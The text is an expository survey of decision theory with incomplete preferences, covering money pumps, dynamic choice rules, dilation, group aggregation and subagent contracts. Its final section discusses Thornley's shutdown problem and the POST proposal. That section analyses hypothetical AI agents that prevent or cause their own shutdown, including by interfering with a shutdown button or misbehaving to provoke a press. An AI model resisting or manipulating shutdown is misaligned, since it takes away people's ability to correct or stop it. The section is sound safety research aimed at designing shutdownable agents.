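Applying the unanimity rule to whole plans does only slightly better. If each winning bet pays 1, the bets on red and on "not red" are together worth exactly 1, and no other combination is worth more at every probability of blue. But if the blue bet pays 1.01 and b is the probability of blue, the bets on blue and on "not blue" are together worth 1.01b + (1 − b), which is more than 1 whenever b is above 0. An agent that is sure the urn contains a blue marble must therefore give up the popular choices.

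How serious this is depends on whether those choices are rational. Gustafsson thinks they are not, and constructs a separate money pump against them. Bradley admits he has no decisive argument for them, but points out that anyone who dismisses them loses one of the main reasons for having imprecise credences.

Following one pair also requires deciding when a series ends. Two bets offered within a minute clearly belong together, but an agent's whole life is also a series of choices. If the agent uses the same pair for life, it behaves exactly like an agent with complete preferences. If it can change pairs, it can end up with something worse than it started with, for example by swapping A for B under one utility function and then B for A− under the other.

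### Keeping to a plan

The agent can choose a plan for the whole series and then carry it out, instead of making each choice separately. In the two-swap case, the possible results are A, B and A−. The agent prefers A to A−, so it plans for either A or B. In Elga's case there are four plans, and the agent excludes refusing both bets because accepting both is better at every probability. If it refuses bet A, it does so as part of a plan to accept bet B.

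Elga objects by comparing two situations in which Sally, who cares only about money, must decide whether to take bet B. In the first she has already refused bet A, and in the second she was never offered it. Her beliefs and bet B's possible gains and losses are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to take the bet in one situation and leave it optional in the other. If breaking a plan doesn't bother her, he thinks a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

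Gustafsson makes related objections to several ways of being resolute, which means following a plan that one would not otherwise choose to follow:

- An agent that acts against its preferences at the moment of choice is irrational.
- An agent that changes its preferences to fit the plan avoids the loss, but this suggests that the original preferences were at fault.
- An agent that makes itself unable to deviate has used an extra option that was not in the original decision tree, and that option might have a cost.
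- An agent that cares about keeping its plans, or about not being money-pumped, for its own sake is giving weight to a sunk cost.

The first of these is a serious problem for an agent with cyclic preferences, which can avoid paying only by refusing a trade it wants. It does not apply to an agent with preference gaps that follows the unanimity rule. At node 2, the agent has no preference between B and A−, so it can keep B without acting against any preference. In general, if the agent follows a plan and no other plan is better under every pair in its set, it will never later prefer to deviate. If it did, changing that part of the plan would have made the whole plan better under every pair.

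Separability remains an obstacle because, if only the options ahead matter, the agent's plan gives it no reason to choose B over A−. This seems a good objection to the claim that Sally would be irrational to break her plan, but a much weaker one to the claim that she can keep it without choosing anything she considers worse. The second claim is enough to show that gaps need not lead to losses. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

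Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes two uses of money pumps. Philosophers usually use them to argue that rationality requires a given axiom, whereas people working on AI safety use them to argue that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy that axiom. Thornley stresses that neither conclusion is a theorem, because both depend on assumptions that could be false. An artificial agent may well keep to its plans even if rationality does not require it to.

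### Petersen's rule

An agent that remembers what it has turned down does not strictly need a plan. It could refuse to choose anything worse than an option it gave up earlier. At node 2 it has given up A, so it cannot take A−. But for Elga's bets, the agent has to count everything it could have reached. The unanimity rule does not rank bet A alone above nothing, so having refused bet A does not stop the agent from refusing bet B too. By refusing bet A, though, the agent also gave up the chance to hold both bets, which is better than holding neither. If it counts that chance, it must accept bet B.

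Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent does the following:

1. It considers the plans that are still available and eliminates any that it ranks below another. It also eliminates any plan that it finds exactly as good as one it has eliminated.
2. Among the remaining plans, it eliminates any that was worse than another plan at an earlier point.
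3. It follows any plan that is left.

In the two-swap case, both B and A− pass the first step at node 2, but the second step eliminates A− because the agent could have kept A. In Gustafsson's four offers, only plans that end with A or B survive at the start, so the agent declines A− and A−−. It may take B at node 3, and if it declines, it keeps A at node 4, because B− is worse than the B it turned down. The agent no longer needs the rule of precaution, since its later choices can't go wrong in the way that rule was meant to prevent.

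Petersen's theorems on avoiding losses require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The preferences need not be transitive. He distinguishes between an unexploitable agent, which is never forced to accept a sure loss, and an opportunistic one, which never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would permit it.

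When outcomes are certain, even an agent that considers one choice at a time is unexploitable, but it need not be opportunistic, as in the two swaps. An agent that plans ahead using Dynamic Strong Maximality is both, and it can reach all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start and no others. Petersen extends this result to uncertain outcomes, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its later choices doesn't need this condition, but it does need the second step of the rule. Petersen shows that backward reasoning with only the first step can still lead to a loss.

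Petersen's proofs assume precise beliefs, so they apply to gaps in value but not directly to Elga's case. They also do not refute Gustafsson, because the second step of the rule violates separability. They show that an agent can have gaps in value and still avoid every sure loss, but they leave open whether breaking the rule would be irrational.

### When a gap no longer shows in the agent's choices

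The drawback of taking past choices into account is that an agent's preferences and current options no longer determine what it may choose. For example, two agents with the same preferences might each be offered A− in exchange for B. The one that started with B may accept, but the one that gave up A to get B must refuse. Someone who saw only the second agent's refusals could easily mistake them for a preference for B over A−.

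Petersen discusses the worry that, after enough choices, an agent following his rule will behave as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the whole decision tree. If a mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, its destination is predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Similarly, an agent that chooses B from a menu of A, B and a slightly improved A might choose the improved A the next time it faces the same menu.

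John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to choose dominated strategies. In a discussion of Petersen's work, Wentworth objected that the agent acts as though it had complete preferences from the moment it chooses a plan, so the completion has merely happened at the start. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Within a single run, the agent's choices may fit one complete ranking. Its gaps appear only when an observer restarts the same decision problem or knows which other plans the agent would have accepted. For shutdown proposals that depend on gaps, it therefore matters whether the agent must lack a preference only when it chooses a plan or also while it carries the plan out.

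A gap can close in a stronger sense when the agent discovers options it had not considered. Suppose it takes B, believing it faces a single choice between A and B, and then learns that it can exchange B for A−. An agent that never takes anything worse than what it knew it could have had must keep B, because A− is worse than A. It had no plan involving A− when it chose B, so this restriction does not come from the plan it adopted.

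Petersen proves that this cannot happen if the longer tree contains only outcomes the agent already knew about. If new outcomes appear, he sets a limit on how much completion can occur. He divides the outcomes into classes so that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent's choice then always remains open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For example, if secure jobs form one class and adventurous careers another, the agent can always choose between the best secure job and the best adventurous career.

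These results about unknown trees exclude chance events. The limit also requires that preferences be transitive and that an agent able to rank X against Y and Y against Z can also rank X against Z. The second condition is more demanding, and ordinary preference gaps often violate it. For example, the agent would prefer the secure job to the adventurous career if the salary were high enough, and it can rank the job at that salary against the job at the present salary, but it can't rank the job at the present salary against the career. The limit suits agents whose gaps separate whole classes of outcomes, but it doesn't cover every agent that a set of utility functions can describe. Separately, an agent composed of several subagents might complete its preferences by contract.

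### When learning makes a credence less precise

Imprecise credences raise a further problem when the agent learns something between choices. Suppose again that its credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and that someone tosses a fair coin independent of H. The agent's credence in heads is exactly 0.5. It then learns whether the coin matches H, which happens if the coin landed heads and H is true, or landed tails and H is false.

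If H has probability p, the probability of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. After a match, the probability of heads is ½p divided by ½, which is p. After a mismatch, it is 1 − p. The agent's credence in heads therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.8 after a match, or 0.2 to 0.9 after a mismatch. Statisticians call this dilation. The agent can know in advance that its credence will become less precise whatever it learns, which seems strange. The reason is that after a match, heads and H must be true or false together, so the agent must have the same credence in both. Keeping heads at 0.5 would mean setting its credence in H to 0.5 as well, although a coin toss gives no evidence about H.

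Now suppose the agent can take either a sure $4 or a bet that pays $10 on heads. Before learning anything, it values the bet at exactly $5 and prefers it. If it learns about the match first, it has four plans:

| Plan | Expected value | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet in either case | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bet only after a match | 2 + 5p | 2.5 | 6 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | 7 − 5p | 6.5 | 3 |
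| Take the $4 in either case | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that chooses by worst case would take the $4 whatever it learned, because the bet's worst expected value is $1 after a match and $2 after a mismatch. If it foresees this, it would pay up to $1 not to find out. Elga concedes this drawback of the reply. He notes that worst-case choice sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, and credits Seidenfeld with showing this in 2004.

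An agent that follows a single probability throughout never has a reason to avoid free information, because it can always ignore what it learns. At p = 0.8, it would bet only after a match, which raises the expected value from $5 to $6, so it would even pay for the information.

Under the unanimity rule, the agent has no preference between the bet and the $4 after either result. If it treats each result as a fresh choice, it may take the $4 either way, although betting either way is better at every probability. Remembering the options it has turned down does not fully solve this, because taking the $4 after one result is part of an acceptable plan if the agent would have bet after the other. The agent therefore has to remember what it planned to do after the result that did not occur. If it does, free information cannot hurt it, because it can still plan to bet after either result and can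 carry out that plan without acting against its preferences. An agent that chooses by worst case could carry out the same plan only by taking a bet that it now ranks below the $4.

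## Merging several agents into one

A set of probability–utility pairs can describe either a single undecided agent or a committee. Each committee member has one pair, and the committee prefers one act to another only when every member does. A gap in the committee's preferences means that its members disagree. The Pareto principle in economics requires a group to keep every preference that all its members share.

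Read this way, the 1989 theorem concerns two Bayesians who differ in both beliefs and values. If they must act on a single probability and utility and keep all their shared strict preferences, they have to adopt one member's pair. If they differed only in beliefs or only in values, they could average the ones that differ, as Levi's *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1990) explains.

The problem extends beyond two people and horse lotteries. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes his own version for any number of people who satisfy Savage's axioms. Under some technical conditions, if the group also satisfies those axioms and respects unanimous strict preferences, its probability function or its utility function must be the same as one member's.

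### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that a group need not adopt a preference just because all its members have it. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, so each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. Each puts his own chance at 85 percent or more, so both prefer the duel. They want opposite results and agree only because they also hold opposite beliefs about who would win.

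Mongin (1997) calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for ranking the options, and that the fact that people prefer one of them is not a reason. The observer has to rely on the people's own reasons, which conflict here. Their agreement is therefore no reason for or against an international organisation funding the bridge.

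Levi's remedy is to consider what each member would prefer if they kept their own values but adopted another member's beliefs. Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, calls this the robust mode of aggregation. It pairs each member's beliefs with each member's values, so a committee of two becomes a committee of four. In the duel, the first man's utilities combined with the second man's beliefs give fighting an expected utility of −4.1 or less, so the enlarged committee has no preference for it.

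This is again the product set, which Levi wanted for a further reason. Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that Levi wanted one standard of rationality for individuals and groups. A group whose members disagree can meet that standard if it has a convex set of probabilities and a separate convex set of utilities. Seidenfeld speculates that this separation goes back to Levi's early conviction that "ought" does not follow from "is". In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (1999), Levi likewise traces his dispute with the 1989 paper to how far belief and value are separable.

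### Keeping the shared preferences

Seidenfeld and colleagues instead respond to the theorem by keeping every shared preference and dropping the requirement of a single probability-utility pair, which leaves gaps in the group's preferences wherever its members disagree. Levi's enlarged committee would lose some of the shared preferences. Suppose one member holds the low view (p = 0.1, u = 0.1) and the other holds the high view (p = 0.3, u = 0.4). Option X gives r in state 1 and a 0.05 chance of B in state 2, while option Y gives an even chance of B in state 1 and gives W in state 2. Both members prefer X to Y, but the enlarged committee also includes a member with the high probability and the low utility, who prefers Y.

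This agreement is probably not spurious. Both members think state 2 is more likely, and both think X is worse than Y in state 1 and better in state 2. They differ only about how likely state 1 is and how much worse X would be there. The low member sees a large but improbable loss, and the high member a small but more probable one. In the duel, by contrast, the two men want opposite outcomes.

The objection's force also depends on who is deciding. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle, which tells an observer what to prefer, from the democratic idea that a group may do what its members unanimously decide. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for the democratic idea too, but not a serious enough one to call it into question. Gilboa and colleagues similarly claim only that society should not cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.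 So a committee with authority over its own affairs can act on its shared preferences even if an adviser would have no reason to endorse them.

Hild raises a separate problem for Levi's proposal: its results depend on how finely we describe the options. Suppose two directors are deciding whether to build a factory abroad. In a coarse description, each assigns utility 0.4 to building and 0 to not building. This description involves no beliefs, so every combination of the directors' beliefs and utilities favours building. A finer description includes the exchange rate. The first director assigns probability 0.9 to a rise, and values the factory at 1 if the rate rises and −5 if it falls. The second assigns probability 0.1 to a rise, and values the factory at −5 if the rate rises and 1 if it falls. Each director's expected utility for building is still 0.4, but the first director's utilities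 combined with the second's beliefs give −4.4, so the committee no longer prefers to build.

Neither director has changed their mind about anything. Hild proves that a robust rule can avoid such changes only if it ignores the mixed combinations. He also proves that under further conditions, such as Pareto optimality, the group's choice can reverse infinitely often as the description becomes more detailed. He reports similar results for rules that merge beliefs and values separately. A defender of Levi can reply that the finer description reveals a disagreement the coarse one concealed, and that a group should respond to it. But then the group can never be sure it has described its options finely enough.

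### Weaker versions of the Pareto principle

Most economists who accept Mongin's objection keep the single pair of probability and utility and limit the Pareto principle to some kinds of agreement. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options for which all members agree on the chances of each outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem then implies that society's utility function must be a linear combination of the members' utility functions.

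The same condition also determines how to merge beliefs. Suppose every member gives an event probability one half. Each is then indifferent between a bet that gives prize A if the event happens and prize B if it doesn't, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event probability one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to show that society's probability function is a linear combination of the members' functions.

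The theorem does not fix the weights, which can even be negative unless further conditions rule that out. In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) derives equal weights from six axioms. The group rescales each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and takes the simple average of the members' probabilities. For the low and high views, this is the separate averaging that ranks Y above X. Brandl accepts such results. In his example, Ann is indifferent between actions f and g, and Bill prefers f, but each likes f because they expect the state in which it yields their own favourite prize. With averaged beliefs and utilities, f is worth 0.5 and g is worth 0.85, so the group ranks g above f.

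Averaging people's beliefs can also ignore what their answers jointly reveal, as Mongin shows with an urn. Suppose 10 percent of the balls are white, and two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks both how likely it is that the number of white draws is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 percent, because the other person would also have to have drawn one. If both give this answer, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Yet every average of their answers is 10 percent. Mongin uses the case against his own suggestion that unanimity binds the observer when people agree about both probabilities and utilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the rule of Gilboa and colleagues, that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule already knows enough to pool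 their private information.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a weaker condition on the group. The group must follow a unanimous preference only if some single belief, held by everyone, would justify each person's preference. No such belief exists for the duel, because no belief can give both men a chance of winning above five sixths. But both members of the committee would still prefer X to Y if they both gave state 1 probability 0.1. The condition therefore excludes the agreement to fight and keeps the agreement on X, which fits the difference between the two cases better than Levi's rule or separate averaging does.

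| Rule | Shared preference for X over Y | Shared preference for the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto principle | Kept | Kept |
| Levi's enlarged committee | Becomes a gap | Becomes a gap |
| Equal averages of beliefs and of utilities | Reversed | Reversed |
| No-betting condition | Kept | Not binding |

### Members who already have gaps

Compromise can be easier when committee members themselves have imprecise credences. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, apply the Pareto principle to members who fit Bewley's model, each with one utility function and a set of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) restate the result in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. If the members' tastes are sufficiently diverse, the group can respect every shared preference and give weight to everyone's tastes as long as the members' sets have at least one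 probability function in common. For instance, if the low member's probability for state 1 ranged from 0.1 to 0.2 and the high member's from 0.2 to 0.3, the group could use 0.2 with any weighted average of their utilities. Two members with precise credences share a probability function only if their credences are identical.

Kurata and Nakamura then ask whether a group should also respect its members' agreement not to rank one option above another. They imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, and a reform whose effects depend on which of two states is actual. Ann gets 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and Bob gets the reverse. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, because Ann's expected utility from the reform is 10 at probability 0.8 and Bob's is 10 at 0.2. Yet their utilities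 from the reform sum to −40 in both states, so a group that weighs them equally must prefer the status quo. Agreement can therefore be spurious even when everyone has the same set of beliefs, if members with different tastes rely on different probabilities in that set.

A group can avoid this by respecting such agreements only when members have the same tastes about the prizes involved. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state has probability 0.7 or more. Ann's probabilities for that state range from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.3. Neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo, but a weaker rule from Danan and colleagues would let the group adopt 0.8 as its only probability and choose the reform. Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, whenever one probability is picked from each member's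 range, the group's set must contain some weighted average of those picked. Picking 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob shows that the set must contain a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, so the group cannot rank the reform at least as high as the status quo either.

### Contracts between subagents

All these rules are for someone outside the committee who has to merge its members' preferences, but the members might also have their own reasons to merge. John Wentworth had earlier modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each of which maximises its own utility and can veto any trade. Such an agent may refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy pizza and also refuse the reverse, so which pizza it ends up with depends on which it started with. Wentworth saw nothing wrong with this, but Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that he was mistaken,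 because the subagents can all do better by signing a contract in advance.

Their example has two subagents, John and David, who share a pizza and receive random offers to replace it:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. If John and David agree to give up these vetoes in exchange for each other's, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are complete.

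This exchange could still leave one subagent worse off if one kind of offer is more common, but the subagents avoid this by randomising. Suppose that in 100 repetitions the committee would have 40 chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and 80 chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni. John always gives up his veto, while David gives up his with probability one half. On average, 40 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 40 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is to replace 40 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which raises each subagent's total utility by 40.

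Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case where the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third, which is the kind of gap the small-improvement test detects. They conclude that any agent with such a gap has an incentive to change its preferences, and that an agent without one maximises a utility function. They apply the same reasoning to financial markets. If traders' combined preferences are incomplete, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

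Wentworth and Lorell also list several weaknesses in their argument. The subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is inconsistent unless a designer or a training process chose the preferences beforehand. If the subagents do look ahead when trading, the value of a pizza depends on what they might later exchange it for. That value changes as time passes and information arrives, so they probably need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking. If the subagents disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities of giving up their vetoes that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might then restore the argument.

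The argument's assumptions about the agent are also open to objection. The loss comes from the veto rule, under which the committee always refuses a trade between options it cannot rank. An agent with gaps in its preferences may accept such a trade, and Petersen's rule lets it avoid sure losses by planning ahead without first completing its preferences. The contract also requires parties who can negotiate and be held to the result. Two departments of a company can do this, but two utility functions that merely describe one person's indecision cannot. Even real subagents may fail to agree on how to divide the gains, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Their argument therefore gives some committees a reason to complete their preferences, but it doesn't show that every agent with gaps will.

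### When the members disagree about the facts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell leave open. Two parties with different beliefs and values, such as two countries or a couple with a household robot, build one machine to act for both. They want a policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both. Critch proves that a policy meets this condition exactly when, for some non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, it maximises

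w₁ × (party 1's expected utility) + w₂ × (party 2's expected utility)

where each party's expected utility uses that party's own beliefs. The proof depends on the machine being able to randomise between policies. The pairs of expected utilities it can achieve then form a convex region, and a straight line touches the region at each Pareto-optimal point. The slope of the line gives the weights.

Critch's main result is that, as the machine makes observations, it must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what it has observed, so priority shifts toward whoever predicted better. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get utility 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when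 it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed weights on their utilities produce this policy. If the weights start equal and shift in this way, Alice has nine times Bob's weight after the robot sees red, so it gives her the cake.

The following conclusion about the subagents is inferred from Critch's result and the 1989 theorem together, and is not a theorem in either work. Suppose two members differ in both beliefs and values, and they sign a Pareto optimal contract that gives both of them positive weight. The committee then ranks acts by a weighted average of its members' tables. This ranking is complete and keeps every strict preference the members share. But by the 1989 theorem, no single probability and state-independent utility can represent it, so the committee is still not the kind of agent that Anscombe and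 Aumann described.

Suppose the low and high members start with equal weights. The high member gave state 1 three times the probability that the low member did, so after state 1 the high member has three times the weight, and the committee values r at 0.325. After state 2 the low member has slightly more weight, and the committee values r at about 0.231. Both values match those in the averaged table. The committee would choose r over a 0.28 chance of B after state 1 but not after state 2, even though neither member's valuation of r depends on the state.

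The high member has won a bet about the state and now has more influence, but an observer who saw only these choices might conclude that state 1 makes r more enjoyable. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* points out that dropping state-independence is enough to allow a continuum of such compromises. An observer then cannot tell from the committee's choices which explanation is right.

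Critch notes that one could also read the weights as the committee's degrees of belief in two hypotheses, each combining a view of how the world works with a view of what is worth pursuing. Evidence for one member's picture of the world would then count as evidence for that member's values. Many people would call this a confusion of "is" and "ought", and Levi's separate sets exclude this kind of link. The effect also compounds over time. If one member assigns twice the probability that the other does to each of ten observations in a row, the ratio of that member's weight to the other's grows by a factor of 1,024, and the committee then behaves almost as if it had adopted that member's pair.

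The contract also faces the objection of spurious unanimity. Alice prefers the bet on the cake to an even split only if she thinks the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if he thinks it is below one third. No shared belief could justify both preferences, so under the no-betting condition their agreement is no reason to favor the contract. Two parties bargaining for themselves may not care, but an adviser who designs the contract for them should, because at least one party is badly wrong about the robot's sensors.

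Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If one of them has evidence that the other lacks, they may do better to trade information before they bet. Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights, since a policy that serves only one party can also be Pareto optimal. Each party may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal to get a larger weight. The contract must stay binding after the observation, because the losing side will want to reopen it. After state 1, the low member would rather have the 0.28 chance of B than r, and would get it if the committee went back to equal weights.

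## Using gaps to make an AI agent neutral about shutdown

Some AI safety researchers want to create gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose, so that the agent has no reason to stop people from shutting it down. They hope this will solve the shutdown problem. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* describes it as the problem of creating an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A machine that did nothing would meet the first two conditions. The third makes the problem hard, because an agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

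Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. As before, an agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is slightly improved, but an agent with a preferential gap between them may still lack a preference after the improvement.

### How complete preferences lead to interference

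Thornley's first theorem, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. If the agent prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem makes six assumptions:

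1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
4. It doesn't care how a lottery divides a given chance between things it is indifferent between.
5. It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now.
6. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

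The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Leaving the button alone and preventing a press lead to the same two prospects, but prevention makes the one where the button stays unpressed more likely. An agent that prefers that prospect will therefore prefer prevention. Thorstad objects mainly to the sixth assumption, which an agent that cares about human requests might violate.

This theorem applies only to an agent that has a preference between the two prospects. Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will usually have one. Suppose an agent makes money for its user. Let s be a short trajectory, a possible course of events in which the agent shuts down early. Let l₁ and l₂ be long trajectories in which it makes $1 and $2 respectively.

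1. To be useful, the agent must prefer l₂ to l₁.
2. Suppose it has no preference between s and l₁.
3. Completeness excludes gaps, so it must be indifferent between s and l₁.
4. Any improvement breaks indifference, so it prefers l₂ to s.

If the agent instead lacks a preference between s and l₂, the same reasoning implies that it prefers s to l₁. Either way, it prefers one length to the other in at least one comparison. An agent that also distinguishes long trajectories worth $3, $4 and so on can be indifferent between s and at most one of them. It has a reason to prevent shutdown when it expects something better than that trajectory, and to cause shutdown when it expects something worse. Causing shutdown is less dangerous than preventing it, but it makes the agent less useful, especially if the agent misbehaves to make people press the button.

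Only step 3 uses completeness. Without it, the agent could have a gap between s and l₁, and that gap could remain after the extra dollar is added. The proof is the small-improvement argument, which an observer uses to detect a gap, but Thornley uses it to show that a designer needs to create one.

### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a money-making agent would prefer $2 to $1 if it shuts down at the same time in both cases, but would have no preference between $1 with an early shutdown and $100 with a late one.

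A trajectory's length here means the time until the agent receives a particular shutdown signal, so an accident does not shorten it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes a rubbish-collecting robot that is certain to receive the signal at the fifth timestep. If it crosses a busy road, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units of utility or none, while waiting for a clear road gives it 3 for certain. Both options lead to trajectories of the same length, so the robot can prefer to wait.

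POST covers only choices between trajectories, but an agent in the real world chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every trajectory length some probability whatever it does. If it assigned zero probability to a length and updated in the usual way, no evidence could persuade it that this length was possible. Every length therefore remains possible whether the agent allows or resists shutdown, and its choice affects only how likely each length is. POST alone does not determine which option the agent prefers.

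### Why gaps between lengths are not enough

An example not taken from Thornley's papers shows what is missing. An agent can leave the shutdown button alone or interfere with it, and interfering uses resources.

| | Chance of a short run | Chance of a long run | Payoff if short | Payoff if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Interfere | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose we describe the agent by a set of utility functions and the unanimity rule, as earlier sections did for agents with unsettled values. Each function adds a bonus b to the payoff of a long run, and the functions differ only in b. If payoffs can be anything from 0 to 10, POST requires b to range from below −10 to above 10. Otherwise the agent would prefer a short run with payoff 10 to a long run with payoff 0, or a long run with payoff 10 to a short run with payoff 0.

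Leaving the button alone is worth 10 + 0.5b, and interfering is worth 9 + 0.9b. Interfering is better when b is above 2.5 and worse when b is below 2.5. The set contains both kinds of function, so the agent has no preference between the two options. If it chooses at random when it has no preference, it will sometimes interfere.

The same problem arises whenever two lotteries differ even slightly in the chance they give to some length. If the bonus for each length can be any number, a large enough bonus can favour either lottery, so the unanimity rule doesn't rank them. An agent that followed this rule would have almost no preferences in practice, since nearly everything it did would slightly affect when it shut down.

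A rule that compares payoffs separately for each run length leads to a different choice. Whether the run is short or long, leaving the button alone has a higher payoff than interfering with it, so the agent leaves it alone. The bonus doesn't affect this choice because the agent never compares a short run with a long one. Thornley aims to show that an agent satisfying POST would follow such a rule.

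### From POST to neutrality

The conditions described here come from the January 2026 version of Thornley's paper. The abstract of the July 2026 revision states the same conclusion.

The first step extends POST to lotteries. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries, or POSL, limits the agent's preferences to such pairs. Thornley suggests that developers could train for POSL directly, and derives it from POST and three further conditions.

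Negative Dominance, the principle at stake in Lederman's case of marbles and matchsticks, allows a preference between two lotteries only if the agent also has a preference between some possible result of one and some possible result of the other. POST rules out preferences between results of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between lotteries that have no length in common. The unanimity rule can violate Negative Dominance, so assuming the principle already goes beyond the usual model of gaps.

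Two conditions deal with lotteries whose lengths partly overlap. Acyclicity forbids preferences that go round in a circle. Non-Arbitrariness requires that if the agent has a preference between any two partly overlapping lotteries, it must also have one in the clearest cases, where one option gives a better result in nearly every state and a worse result in none. Thornley shows that these clear cases can form a circle. The simplest version uses three equally likely states and counts two out of three as "nearly every":

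| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short, $3 | Short, $3 | Short, $3 |
| B | Short, $2 | Short, $2 | Long, $5 |
| C | Short, $1 | Long, $4 | Long, $4 |
| D | Long, $3 | Long, $3 | Long, $3 |
| E | Short, $5 | Long, $2 | Long, $2 |
| F | Short, $4 | Short, $4 | Long, $1 |

Each option is better than the next in two states and has a different length in the third, and F is better than A in the same way. The agent would therefore have to prefer A to B, B to C, and so on, ending with F to A. To avoid this cycle, it must have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Adding more states extends the argument to stricter readings of "nearly every".

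The second step adds a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Suppose lottery X is a mixture of parts X₁, X₂ and so on, and the agent has no preference between any two of them. Suppose lottery Y is a mixture of parts Y₁, Y₂ and so on, perhaps with different probabilities. If each X part is at least as good as the matching Y part, and at least one is better than its match, the agent must prefer X to Y.

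Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour a customer gets. The customer has no preference between the flavours, and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Paying seems pointless, since it would change only the chance of getting each flavour.

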